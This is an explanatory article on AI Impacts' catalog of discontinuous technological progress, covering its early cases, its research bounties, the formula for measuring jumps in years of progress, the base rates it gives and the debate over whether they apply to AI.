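# AI Impacts' early catalog of discontinuous technological progress

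## What was the catalog, and what did it contain?

AI Impacts is a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, particularly when AI might match human abilities and how suddenly. Katja Grace, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, led it. A report from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving credits Grace and Paul Christiano with much of the work of those years on forecasting human-level AI, then a small field. On 31 December 2014, the project published the web page *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress*, a catalog of occasions when a technology made many years' worth of progress at once. AI Impacts wanted the catalog to help it judge how likely AI is to make a similar jump.

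The most extreme case was the atomic bomb. Grace (2015) announced the list nine days later in a blog post, *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, and used tree stumps to illustrate the jump. The weight of explosive needed to blow up one stump in the year 800 could have blown up a little more than three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. She estimated this as about 6,000 years of progress in one step.

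AI Impacts defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from its past trend. The measure, or *metric*, can be any quantity that tracks progress, such as explosive energy per kilogram. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives a small example from computer chess, where the rating of the best program jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of progress. That would be too small for the catalog's later categories, in which a moderate discontinuity is worth 10 to 100 years and a large one at least 100.

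AI Impacts looks for jumps in quantities that were already rising and that somebody was trying to raise. It excludes the first appearance of a product. The number of Xootr scooters in the world, for example, went from zero to one on a particular day, which would count as infinitely many years of progress, and the same is true of every product.

A *base rate* is how often something happens across a class of similar cases, and the class a forecaster chooses is the *reference class*. Forecasters use the base rate as a first estimate for a new case before they look at what is special about it. For example, an insurer who knows only a driver's age starts from the accident rate for drivers of that age. Here the reference class is past technologies, the event is a large discontinuity, and the new case is AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) proposes finding out how common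 these discontinuities have been, using that rate as a baseline for AI, and then adjusting it for evidence specific to AI.

### Why the question came first

A forecasting project can measure how fast AI is improving, how far it has to go, and how quickly automation is replacing workers. Grace argued in January 2015 that these measurements are useful if AI reaches human level gradually, by a continuation of processes already under way. If progress is abrupt and uneven, they are "much less informative". So it makes sense for a small project to find out which sort of progress to expect before collecting them.

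That seems right, but extrapolating the trend can still give a rough latest date for a capability, because a discontinuity brings the capability earlier than the trend would have. This holds only if the trend itself doesn't slow down.

Grace had also noticed that when surveys asked AI researchers about the rate of progress, their answers implied a much later arrival of human-level AI than when surveys simply asked for a date. She thought this might mean the researchers expected a burst of unusually fast progress at some point, but the evidence was very preliminary and she allowed for many other explanations.

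AI Impacts also argued that if advanced AI arrives in a large discontinuity, it is more likely to shift power sharply, to come sooner than predicted and to be dangerous, and that researchers should then work more on preparation and warning signs than on predicting dates. Grace was spending a good deal of time on such scenarios when the catalog appeared. From September 2014 into the following year, she ran an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, with sessions on the speed of an intelligence explosion and on whether one party could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Some observers thought a massive jump was likely because software can improve through sudden insights and a new algorithm can be used without building a factory.

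The history of other technologies was an easy place to start. The team usually read just enough about each case to check that progress really had been abrupt and to get approximate rates before and during the jump. Grace intended to return to the important cases later. In January 2015 she mostly hoped to learn how fast and how far jumps go, how unexpected they are, and whether they tend to follow a great intellectual insight, the discovery of a new natural phenomenon or a large upfront investment. It is harder to estimate how often jumps happen from such a list, because it has no entries for the technologies that never jumped. However, *Discontinuous Progress*, by the independent researcher Nuño Sempere, quotes a later call for further cases in which AI Impacts does state the aim of "providing a base rate".

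### The early list, by date

The catalog's page is dated 31 December 2014, but AI Impacts last updated it on 10 December 2020, and the list now on it comes from the 2020 investigation, a much larger study that Grace led. Entries such as the Pyramid of Djoser and the steamship *Great Eastern* therefore don't belong in an account of the 2014 list. The original text is no longer on the page, so the evidence for it has to come from other things that Grace and AI Impacts wrote around that time.

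In her post of 9 January 2015, the closest in time, Grace counted a couple of really big jumps, a couple of smaller ones, a bunch of "potentially interesting but uncertain cases", and a large stock of claimed discontinuities that the team had not yet investigated. She named only the two big ones. One was nuclear weapons, which had their own page from the first day, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014). The other was high-temperature superconductivity. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, and in 1986 physicists discovered a class of materials that do so at higher temperatures than they had thought possible. Grace estimated the jump in the record temperature at about 150 years of progress.

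A well-known leap that nobody has examined can disappear once someone picks a metric and finds the data. For example, AI Impacts' *Sitemap* lists a 2015 blog post on penicillin and syphilis, but in its later case study AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' worth of progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis.

Later, in August 2015, AI Impacts began offering money for new cases. On its bounty page, it counted "two good examples (and one moderate example)". The two good examples are again nuclear weapons and superconductors, but AI Impacts did not name the moderate one. The count is hard to date to the month because AI Impacts edited the page at least once more, to close the offer. It is also unclear why a couple of smaller jumps had become one. A case may have failed a check, or Grace may have set the bar higher when money was involved.

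In an interview of 30 September 2016 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had awarded AI Impacts a grant, Grace said that nuclear weapons were "really the only case" of a discontinuity substantially above 100 years (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Katja Grace*). Superconductors came close to 100 years, noticeably less than the figure she had given the year before. Most of the other technologies she had studied showed either no discontinuity or one of about 10 to 30 years. She concluded that big jumps are fairly rare and should not be the default expectation.

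This remark also helps to date the list now on the page. AI Impacts later estimated that the first transatlantic telegraph cable represented more than 2,000 years of progress and the *Great Eastern* around 400. Grace could hardly have called nuclear weapons the only one if either had been among the checked cases in September 2016.

On 23 February 2018 AI Impacts published its page on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The project counted "around five" verified discontinuities of more than about ten years, along with several other likely cases. A footnote lists only four, which is close enough to fit "around five": nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and "somewhat faster aeroplanes". AI Impacts revised the page in May 2020, but the count must be older, because by then the project was counting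 dozens of discontinuities.

The rocket cars and the aeroplanes may have been the couple of smaller jumps of January 2015, but no dated source shows it. The aeroplane is probably the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet whose 1956 speed record was 19 years ahead of the trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020). That page dates from February 2020, and it is unknown whether airspeed was on the list in 2014. The rocket cars are a weak example of a discontinuity. AI Impacts (2019) found no discontinuity of more than ten years in land speed records as a whole, and jumps of 12 to 25 years appeared only if the history was divided into several separate straight lines.

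### Money for examples

Grace (2015) announced the bounties in *Introducing research bounties* on 7 August 2015, as an experiment in research methods. AI Impacts would pay between $50 and $500 for a good example of discontinuous progress, and between $20 and $100 for an example of someone acting against a risk at least fifteen years ahead. To enter the first, people had only to email a paragraph that put the claim in the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B" and gave sources, ideally including measurements over time.

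Four things raised the price of an example:

- Size: ideally more than 20 times the normal annual progress.
- Sharpness: ideally within less than a year.
- Breadth: a metric for a whole category of software, say, was worth more than one for a single version of a single program.
- Rarity: AI Impacts expected each further example to be less interesting than the last, so early entries had an advantage.

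AI Impacts guessed that it would pay about $500 for another case as good as nuclear weapons. It would also consider cases that intuitively seemed abrupt but did not fit the measure of years. These terms made sense for finding striking cases to study, but the entries would not be a fair sample of technological history, because people had a financial reason to submit the most dramatic events they knew.

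Jeremy Hsu, a science journalist, reported the offer in *Discover* while it was still open. His article, *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, introduced AI Impacts as an initiative of researchers from Grace's institute and the University of California, Berkeley, with funding from Elon Musk, and gave the same two large cases. It opened with Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, which helps explain why anyone would pay to hear about discontinuities, even in something as far from AI as the maximum temperature of superconductors.

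Submissions soon came in faster than AI Impacts could check them. Replying to a question under the announcement, it warned of a substantial delay and said that new participants were now more likely to suggest something already in the queue. The bounty closed on 3 November 2016. In April 2020, Grace apologized to contributors who still had not been paid. AI Impacts thanks four contributors by name, Stephen Jordan, Jesko Zimmermann, Bren Worth and Finan Adamson, along with unnamed others.

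### From a handful of cases to 88

Most of the catalog's growth came late in the investigation. According to AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019), a number of people contributed from at least 2015 to 2019, but the February 2018 footnote still had only four documented cases. AI Impacts published its study of land speed in July 2019, and those of airspeed and superconducting temperatures on the same day in February 2020. Early that year the project's total was 68 discontinuities of more than ten years. By April it was 88, and Grace (2020) presented the results in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The study's other main authors were Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo.

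| Date | Discontinuities according to AI Impacts | Of these, at least about 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | a couple of very big jumps, a couple of smaller ones | nuclear weapons, superconductors |
| August 2015 to November 2016 | two good examples, one moderate | nuclear weapons, superconductors |
| February 2018 | "around five" verified, four named | no separate count |
| Early 2020 | 68, in 17 trends | 37 |
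| April 2020 | 88, in 20 trends | 39 |

The table makes the growth look steeper than it was, because AI Impacts changed what it counted. In the early years it counted cases, and nuclear weapons were one case. In 2020 it counted each departure of a metric from its *trend*, meaning the metric's past course extended forward as a straight line or an exponential curve. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, therefore counts twice, once for the speed of passengers and once for the speed of a military payload. The 88 discontinuities come from 63 events.

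Many of the discontinuities are also weak. In the 2020 investigation, a discontinuity counted as *robust* if a researcher judged that it departed clearly from a well-formed trend, and only 20 of the 88 met that standard. Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both robust and large, and now top AI Impacts' catalog: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the flight of 1919, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7. Only nuclear weapons and superconductors appear by name in Grace's post of January 2015. The Fairey Delta 2 is in the next group, which contains five events with robust but moderate discontinuities, and the rocket cars are in neither group.

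## How does the catalog measure a jump, and how solid are the numbers?

To work out the size of a jump, AI Impacts takes the progress since the last data point, divides it by the past rate of progress per year, and subtracts the years that have gone by:

*discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed*

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. A metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the trend is exponential, the same calculation uses doublings instead of units.

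Because of the subtraction, a late catch-up doesn't count as a jump. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in a day, the measured jump is zero. This suits a forecaster who wants to know whether something can arrive ahead of its expected date, although people living through that day would still see an abrupt change.

Estimating the past rate takes more judgment. The researchers choose a stretch of the metric's history and take the average rate between its first and last points, so the result depends on where the stretch begins. They assume progress was linear or exponential unless the data very clearly show something else, and they lean toward exponential in doubtful cases. When progress speeds up, they switch to the faster rate after two jumps in a row, but not after one.

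AI Impacts didn't write this method down until 2019, and its methods had varied before then. The early catalog's figures therefore come from a looser version of the method, so small differences between the early and late numbers don't mean much.

### Three worked cases

The table applies the formula to the catalog's two big early cases and to the aeroplane that was probably one of its smaller ones. The explosives row uses an exponential trend, and the other two rows use linear trends.

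| Metric | Last record | New record | Past rate | Progress, in years | Years elapsed | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive power per kilogram (TNT = 1) | 1.85 in 1942 | about 4,500 in 1945 | one doubling in 605 years | about 6,800 | 3 | about 6,800 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 35 K in 1986 | 93 K in 1987 | 0.41 K a year | 141 | 1 | 140 years |
| Official airspeed record | 822 mph in 1955 | 1,132 mph in 1956 | 16 mph a year | just under 20 | about half | 19 years |

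Grace (2015) estimated the size of the jump in explosive power using round numbers. Explosive power per kilogram had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times at once. Each doubling had therefore taken at least 550 years, and at that rate eleven would take a little over 6,000. AI Impacts later rounded its own result up to about 7,000 years. Both figures slightly understate the jump because they compare the weight of the whole bomb with the weight of the chemical explosive alone.

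Chemical bonds don't hold enough energy for chemical explosives to match the atomic bomb, so the figure is not a forecast that chemists would have done so around the year 8700. The exact figure also depends heavily on the curve. A straight line through the same points gives almost four million years, and an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder gives more than 3,000, so the jump is enormous with any of these curves.

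The superconductor figure is less stable. Grace's 2015 post reported a jump of about 150 years in 1986. AI Impacts later split this into two steps. In 1986, the first of the new ceramic superconductors raised the record from about 23 K to 35 K. That was 39 years of progress at the old rate, but 13 years had passed since the previous record, so the jump was 26 years. The big jump came a year later, with YBa2Cu3O7. Grace judged only this later step to be robust, because the earlier trend was not very even.

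The jump from 35 K to 93 K equals 140 years of progress on a straight-line trend, but only about 33 years on an exponential one. The record had doubled roughly three times between 1911 and 1986, or once every 24 years, and the jump was about one and a half doublings. At 33 years, it would be a moderate discontinuity. But the straight line fits the older records better, because each doubling took longer than the one before, so 140 years is the more defensible figure.

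The airspeed record is well documented. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, the test pilot Peter Twiss set it on 10 March 1956 and beat the old record by more than 300 mph. An American F-100 Super Sabre had set the old record only the year before. The evidence for the trend is weaker. AI Impacts took the earlier records from a Wikipedia list that it had not verified, and it counted only official records by aircraft that could take off under their own power, which excludes rocket planes dropped from bombers. After Twiss's flight, airspeed records rose by 129 mph a year until 1965. At that pace, his 310 mph gain would have been less than two and a half years of progress, though nobody could have known the new pace in 1956.

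### The choice of metric

Energy per kilogram matters a lot if an aircraft has to carry the bomb. A government that only wanted a lot of explosive energy would look at energy per dollar, and by that measure there was no jump. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that one additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. The average over the first nine bombs, including development costs, was about $111,000 per ton. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton.

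These figures are weak, as AI Impacts admits. The cost of an additional bomb comes from an anecdote in which Charles Sweeney, the pilot who dropped the bomb on Nagasaki, told an admiral just before takeoff that it cost about $25 million. The TNT price covers only the explosive, whereas the nuclear price covers a complete weapon, so conventional bombs were more expensive than the comparison suggests. AI Impacts also lacks a long series of explosives prices, so it can't convert the change in cost into years of progress. It concludes only that nuclear weapons did not clearly lower the cost of explosives. They did eventually become cheap, at very roughly $400 per ton under an American plan from 2013.

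An earlier version of the comparison appears to misstate the bomb's yield. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace 2015) compared the $25 million bomb with $21 million for an equivalent amount of TNT, and gave the bomb's yield as 200 kilotons. The later case study uses 20 kilotons, which fits the prices. At the 44 cents a pound that AI Impacts found for TNT, 20,000 tons would have cost about $18 million and 200,000 tons about $176 million, far more than the bomb.

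Grace also noted that the cost of *using* the weapon might have changed more suddenly. One plane can deliver a nuclear bomb, but delivering the same energy in small bombs takes a fleet of planes and crews, which cost far more than the explosives. So even cost can be measured in several ways, which may give different results.

The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 shows the same problem. AI Impacts measured how fast a 140-character message could cross the ocean, and by that measure the cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the previous trend. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

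The Eiffel Tower may be the most extreme case. AI Impacts puts it almost 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structures still standing at the time. The all-time record had risen by only about 23 meters in the more than four thousand years since the Great Pyramid, so almost any advance looks huge compared with that rate. The record for freestanding structures still standing had been growing quickly since 1874.

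Measuring jumps in years of progress has a general weakness, because a modest improvement can count as centuries if the earlier trend was slow, and even a very large one may count as little if the trend was fast. If a metric doubles every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did for a long time, it would have to improve about a quadrillionfold at once to jump a century ahead of the trend. A count of large discontinuities will therefore tend to miss leaps in the technologies that are already improving fastest.

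### The choice of trend

Sometimes the size of a jump hardly depends on the metric and depends almost entirely on the shape of the trend curve, as with the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. That seems fair, because the *Persia*, the largest ship in the world three years earlier, was only about 4% bigger than the largest of these warships. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons by the old British formula for cargo capacity, about six times as much as any of the warships.

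If warships were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years early by capacity and 407 by weight. But the warship data also fit a *hyperbola*, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity, in this case around 1869. On that curve, ships reach every size by then, so the ship could be at most 11 years early by capacity, or 13 by weight in a similar calculation.

The hyperbola described the growth up to 1858 quite well, and somebody extrapolating at the time would have had reason to prefer it. But it limits the discontinuity to 11 years however large the ship is, and its forecast failed, since ships did not become infinitely large. Grace was unsure what to make of this, but still counted the ship among the large robust discontinuities. A ship six times the size of its rivals was almost certainly exceptional, though the figure of 400 years is much less certain.

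Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the same ship about 40 years ahead by length. It was 211 meters long, and no ship exceeded that until 1899. This estimate measures how long other ships took to catch up, while AI Impacts measures how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same size. Using length instead of tonnage probably explains little of the difference between the two estimates. If ships keep their proportions, length goes through a third as many doublings as volume, both in the jump and in the earlier trend, so the number of years is the same.

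Sempere's figures for journeys around the world show how much the size of a jump can depend on whether progress is measured on a logarithmic scale. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress means hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it means halvings of the travel time. Halvings make more sense here because a straight-line trend would eventually predict a journey of less than zero hours.

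The number of jumps in land speed records depends on how many trend lines are fitted to them. AI Impacts (2019) counts four jumps using several lines. The jumps disappear with a single straight line, which averages the slow years with the fast ones. Jet cars took over in the 1960s, and the rate of progress rose from 1.8 mph a year to 164. The history looks more like a change of pace than a series of jumps, and Grace describes it in much the same way.

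A recent result in superconductivity is a useful illustration, though it is not in the catalog. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) describes squeezing tiny crystals of a mercury-based ceramic, cooling them to 4.2 K and then suddenly releasing the pressure. The crystals kept most of the improvement from the pressure. This raised the record superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure from 133 K, set in 1993, to 151 K.

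At the pre-1986 rate of 0.41 K a year, those 18 degrees equal 44 years of progress. Subtracting the 33 years that had passed leaves a discontinuity of 11 years, just enough to count as moderate. At the later rate of 5.7 K a year, the same improvement should have taken about three years, so it came some 30 years late. AI Impacts' rule about new trends favors the later rate, so there would be no discontinuity under its method.

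Even then the match is imperfect, because the later rate comes from a series that includes a material superconducting only under very high pressure. If the metric allows high pressure, 151 K is not a record, since another material had reached up to 260 K by 2019. The new state is also fragile. Deng and colleagues kept it for at least three days at 77 K, but one sample lost part of its gain when they warmed it to room temperature.

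A large discontinuity also need not surprise everyone, because the formula compares an event with only one trend line, and people at the time may have known much more. The first intercontinental missile was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross at all, far faster than any bomber. Grace points out that anyone following rocket speeds could have seen the jump coming.

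### Picking metrics to fit the story

A critic can object that researchers have so much freedom in how they measure progress that they will find whatever they are looking for. Nuclear weapons can look like a jump when measured by energy per kilogram but like ordinary progress when measured by cost. Almost any change also looks smooth over a short enough interval. If researchers can nearly always find both a smooth metric and a jumpy one, then finding either is very weak evidence about whether progress was discontinuous.

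AI Impacts tried to limit this by leaving out contrived metrics, such as the amount of seltzer delivered each week to Grace's street from one grocery store, over the period when her household discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer. It also left out quantities that almost nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and metrics that closely copied ones it already knew contained a jump. These rules don't help with the nuclear case, where energy per kilogram and energy per dollar are both natural things to measure.

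The "robust" label excludes departures from short, noisy or sparse trends. For the Eiffel Tower, it applies to the 54-year result but not to the result of almost 10,000 years, which seems right. But the researcher assigns the label by judgment, without a statistical test, and it indicates only that a departure from the trend is clear. The size of a robust discontinuity can still be very uncertain, as it is for the *Great Eastern*.

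AI Impacts says its data probably contain "many minor errors", judging by how many it had already found and how unreliable its sources are. Missing records are a bigger worry than wrong ones, because a gap can make several small steps look like one large jump. The cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 each appear more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts thinks this could easily reflect its own ignorance of earlier machines. The superconductor series has a less serious gap. Grace noticed a chart showing another material between the steps of 1986 and 1987, though she did not expect it to change the conclusion.

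Grace thought that more careful work might change the list of ten large robust events by one or two, and said she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three. She reasoned that the project looks for very large effects, so small errors rarely matter. This argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, where the data would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds or more to make the jump ordinary. It is less convincing for superconductors, where the jump of 140 years is not far above the 100-year cutoff, or for the smaller discontinuities, where a different starting date for the trend can remove them.

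## How often does technology jump?

Even an accurate list of jumps can't show how often technology jumps unless we know how many technologies were examined. The early catalog's two big cases would make big jumps very common if AI Impacts had examined four technologies, but extremely rare if it had examined a thousand. On the catalog's page, AI Impacts still doesn't say how many trends it searched.

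The early catalog could support only a loose judgment. AI Impacts wrote in its page on AGI, first published in 2018, that discontinuities of more than about ten years "seem to be rare in technological progress". The short list of verified cases is some evidence for this, since people hoping for a bounty should have found more big jumps if they were common. But many claims were still unchecked, so the list was short partly because researchers had not had time to verify them.

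### What the 2020 investigation counted

By 2020 the project had a denominator for estimating how often technology jumps. AI Impacts had collected around ninety suggestions of technological change that might have been discontinuous. They came from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts, the bounty, and a search of Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each suggestion, the researchers looked for data on related metrics. In their invented example, if somebody told them that fishing hooks had become radically stronger in 1997, they might look up the strength of hooks over time, their cost, and the number of fish a single hook could catch.

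This process gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. AI Impacts counted the discontinuities in these trends as follows:

| | All of at least 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

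The often-quoted 32% rests on only ten events, some of which count more than once. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the twelve trends because AI Impacts tracked the tallest structures in several overlapping ways, and the *Great Eastern* accounts for two, one for capacity and one for weight. Counted by area, the share is higher, with nine of the 21 areas (43%) having a large robust discontinuity.

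AI Impacts calls its results "a loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. People suggested technologies that seemed to have jumped, and the researchers then chose metrics likely to show the jumps, so a trend that nobody had found remarkable had little chance of being included. The team didn't try to measure how often jumps occur in a well-defined class of metrics, which would have been hard anyway because good historical data are rare.

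Other factors lower the figures. The researchers examined some trends for only a limited period and could have missed jumps outside it. About fifty suggestions were still unexamined or unfinished, and the team dropped many for lack of data. Poor data also make it hard for a real jump to qualify as robust. For example, book prices fell steeply with the printing press, but AI Impacts found the earlier price trend too ambiguous to say whether this was a substantial discontinuity.

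The selection probably matters more, since it affected the choice of both technologies and metrics. The true rate is likely below the "upper bound", but this isn't guaranteed.

### From a share of trends to a yearly rate

Forecasters usually want to know the chance of a jump within some period. The 32% figure doesn't give this because it covers histories of very different lengths, from about a century for superconductors to many thousands of years for tall structures. Jumps of ten years can be "rare" and still turn up in more than half of the trends, because something that seldom happens in any one year can easily happen once in a long history.

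AI Impacts reports that a trend had, on average, 0.001 large robust discontinuities per year, or one every thousand years. When it pools the years from all metrics, the rate is around 0.02% a year.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that a metric resembles the 38 trends. A 0.1% chance of a jump each year gives about a 2% chance over the next twenty years, and a 0.02% chance each year gives about 0.4%.

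The higher rate comes from calculating a rate for each trend and averaging them. Every trend has the same weight, whether its records cover eighty years or eight thousand, so a short trend with a single jump strongly affects the average. Superconductors had one large robust discontinuity in roughly a century, or 0.01 a year. The twelve trends with such a jump averaged 0.002 a year, so their rates total about 0.024, and superconductors would account for about two fifths of that.

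The pooled rate gives every year equal weight, including years when hardly anybody was trying to improve anything. AI Impacts warns that the rate depends heavily on how often a series begins with thousands of years of poor data. The altitude series begins around 350,000 BC, so it probably supplies most of the years in the pool.

The two rates also seem to cover different kinds of discontinuity. AI Impacts describes the pooled rate as discontinuities per year, without restricting it to large robust ones. If the rate covers all 88 discontinuities, the pool contains about 440,000 years, which fits the length of the altitude series. If it covers only the 14 large robust ones, the pool contains about 70,000 years, far less than the altitude series alone. So 0.02% is probably the rate for all discontinuities, and the matching rate for large robust ones would be nearer 0.003% per year, or less than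 0.1% over twenty years.

I would not use a pool like that for a modern technology.

Nine of the ten large robust events happened between 1858 and 1987, so neither yearly rate describes a steady process. Those nine events produced 11 discontinuities. If all 38 trends had run for all 130 years, the rate would be about 0.2% a year, or roughly 4% over twenty years. Accounting for the trends that didn't exist for the whole period would raise this figure, but the figure is also inflated because the period was chosen to start and end with a jump.

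We can also count discontinuities per advance instead of per year. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities. For a metric with one new record a year, this implies about a 25% chance of one over twenty years, more than ten times the figure from the average yearly rate. That is surely too high for most such metrics, because sparse series push the average up. For example, the explosives series has about five data points in more than a thousand years, one of which is the atomic bomb, while the airspeed series has about sixty in half a century and no large jump.

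On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

The obvious way to avoid a biased sample is to start with technologies that nobody picked for their jumps. Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, did this with 50 entries from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, ranging from aviation and printing to condoms, candles and roller coasters. Wikipedia's editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities when they compiled the list, though they may well have favored famous technologies and ones from the English-speaking world.

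Sempere read briefly about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether it had plausibly had a discontinuity and, if so, whether it was big, medium or small. Sempere used no formula and often had no data series. The method could therefore include technologies that are hard to measure, but it relied on one person's impressions. Sempere suspected that somebody interested in discontinuities would see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's judgments.

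Of the 50 technologies, 19 seemed to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the discontinuities (24% of the technologies) were big: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminum, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. Sempere guessed that a thorough investigation would confirm about a third of these twelve as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, which would be about four, or 8% of the 50.

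The same list also gives very different yearly rates, depending on when the count starts and whether printing is included. Counting from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big discontinuity was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year. Excluding printing and counting from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the average was 88 years, or about 1% a year. Because these waits come only from technologies that did jump, Sempere multiplied the 1% by a rough 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity, which gives 0.1% a year. That matches AI Impacts' average, but the match is weak support because the 10% depends on the guess that a third of the cases would survive.

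A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two projects had measured different parts of one process, and set out its five stages:

1. all technologies
2. candidates that somebody had suggested might be discontinuous
3. strong candidates, which still looked promising after some cursory research
4. discontinuities, where the data showed more than ten years of unexpected progress
5. large and robust discontinuities

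AI Impacts' 32% is roughly the share of strong candidates that proved to have a large robust discontinuity. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that look like strong candidates. Multiplying the two gives about 8%, the same as Sempere's lower estimate.

The researcher could also check part of the list, because AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies. It had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Leaving out one doubtful candidate makes the share three out of seven, or about 43%, which would raise the 8% figure to about 10%. Sempere correctly answered that eight cases are too few to distinguish 43% from 32%. If the true share were 32%, finding two discontinuities in eight cases would be about as likely as finding three.

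Sempere nevertheless thought 8% might be too high. Some entries are whole fields, such as robotics, and a field with many technologies could easily contain one jump even if jumps are rare. To test this, Sempere sorted the list into 21 broad entries and 29 narrow ones. Big discontinuities appeared in 24% of each group, and medium ones in 29% of the broad entries and 10% of the narrow ones. The results give the idea some support for medium jumps and none for big ones, although there were only five big ones in the broad group and seven in the narrow group.

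Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought a 24% chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history was reasonable, but asked whether each of the twelve cases was the kind of jump that matters for AI. Aviation, spaceflight and PCR seemed to Shah to introduce new abilities, with no earlier progress to compare. So did nuclear weapons, although they had an enormous effect at once. Shah saw the petroleum boom as people switching to a better product, and thought it more relevant to ask whether heating a home or traveling a long way suddenly became much easier. Radar improved quickly because governments put great effort into it during the war. A jump in car production was unsurprising because hardly anyone had been trying to speed it up before. Radio looked like fast progress through frequent innovations.

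Shah also doubted that the transistor was a discontinuity. Sempere meant the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible, but it was at first slower and less reliable than the transistors it later replaced. Another commenter added that the number of computations a dollar could buy kept growing at practically the same rate when the MOSFET appeared.

That leaves printing, rockets and probably aluminum, or three of the 50 technologies. Adding nuclear weapons makes four, which happens to be 8% again. Shah admitted knowing little about most of these fields, so this tally is no more reliable than Sempere's. But it shows how much of the 24% depends on what someone counts as a discontinuity.

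### Which metrics jumped

The jumps were spread unevenly across the 38 trends. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely they tracked what people wanted from a technology. A *product feature*, such as a ship's size, is a desirable characteristic of a usable product but falls well short of the product's whole purpose. A *product performance proxy*, such as the amount of cotton one worker can gin in a day, comes closer to that purpose. A *technical feature* is a basic physical quantity, such as light intensity.

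| Type of metric | Trends | With any discontinuity | With a large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are small, and the first row is weaker evidence than it looks because the trends for structures and ships overlap. The difference is still plausible, because a builder can push a single feature very far by giving up others. The Paris Gun fired a shell about 25 miles into the air, far above the previous record AI Impacts knew of. But it carried a small payload, wore out its barrel quickly and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years.

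Sudden leaps are harder in metrics that capture close to the whole purpose of a product, because many parts usually have to improve together. The 32% is therefore probably too high a starting point for forecasts about such metrics.

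## Does the historical rate apply to AI?

Forecasters who accept a base rate still have to decide whether AI is like the technologies used to calculate that rate. People had argued about this for years, and Grace was disappointed by how seldom anyone changed their mind. In AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* she explained that much of the evidence seemed to be in personal conversations, so she had started writing it down. The result was the project's 2018 page on AGI.

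AI Impacts first judged that a large jump would be extremely unlikely if we knew nothing particular about AGI. It then considered eleven reasons AGI might be special and found none convincing, but it called the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

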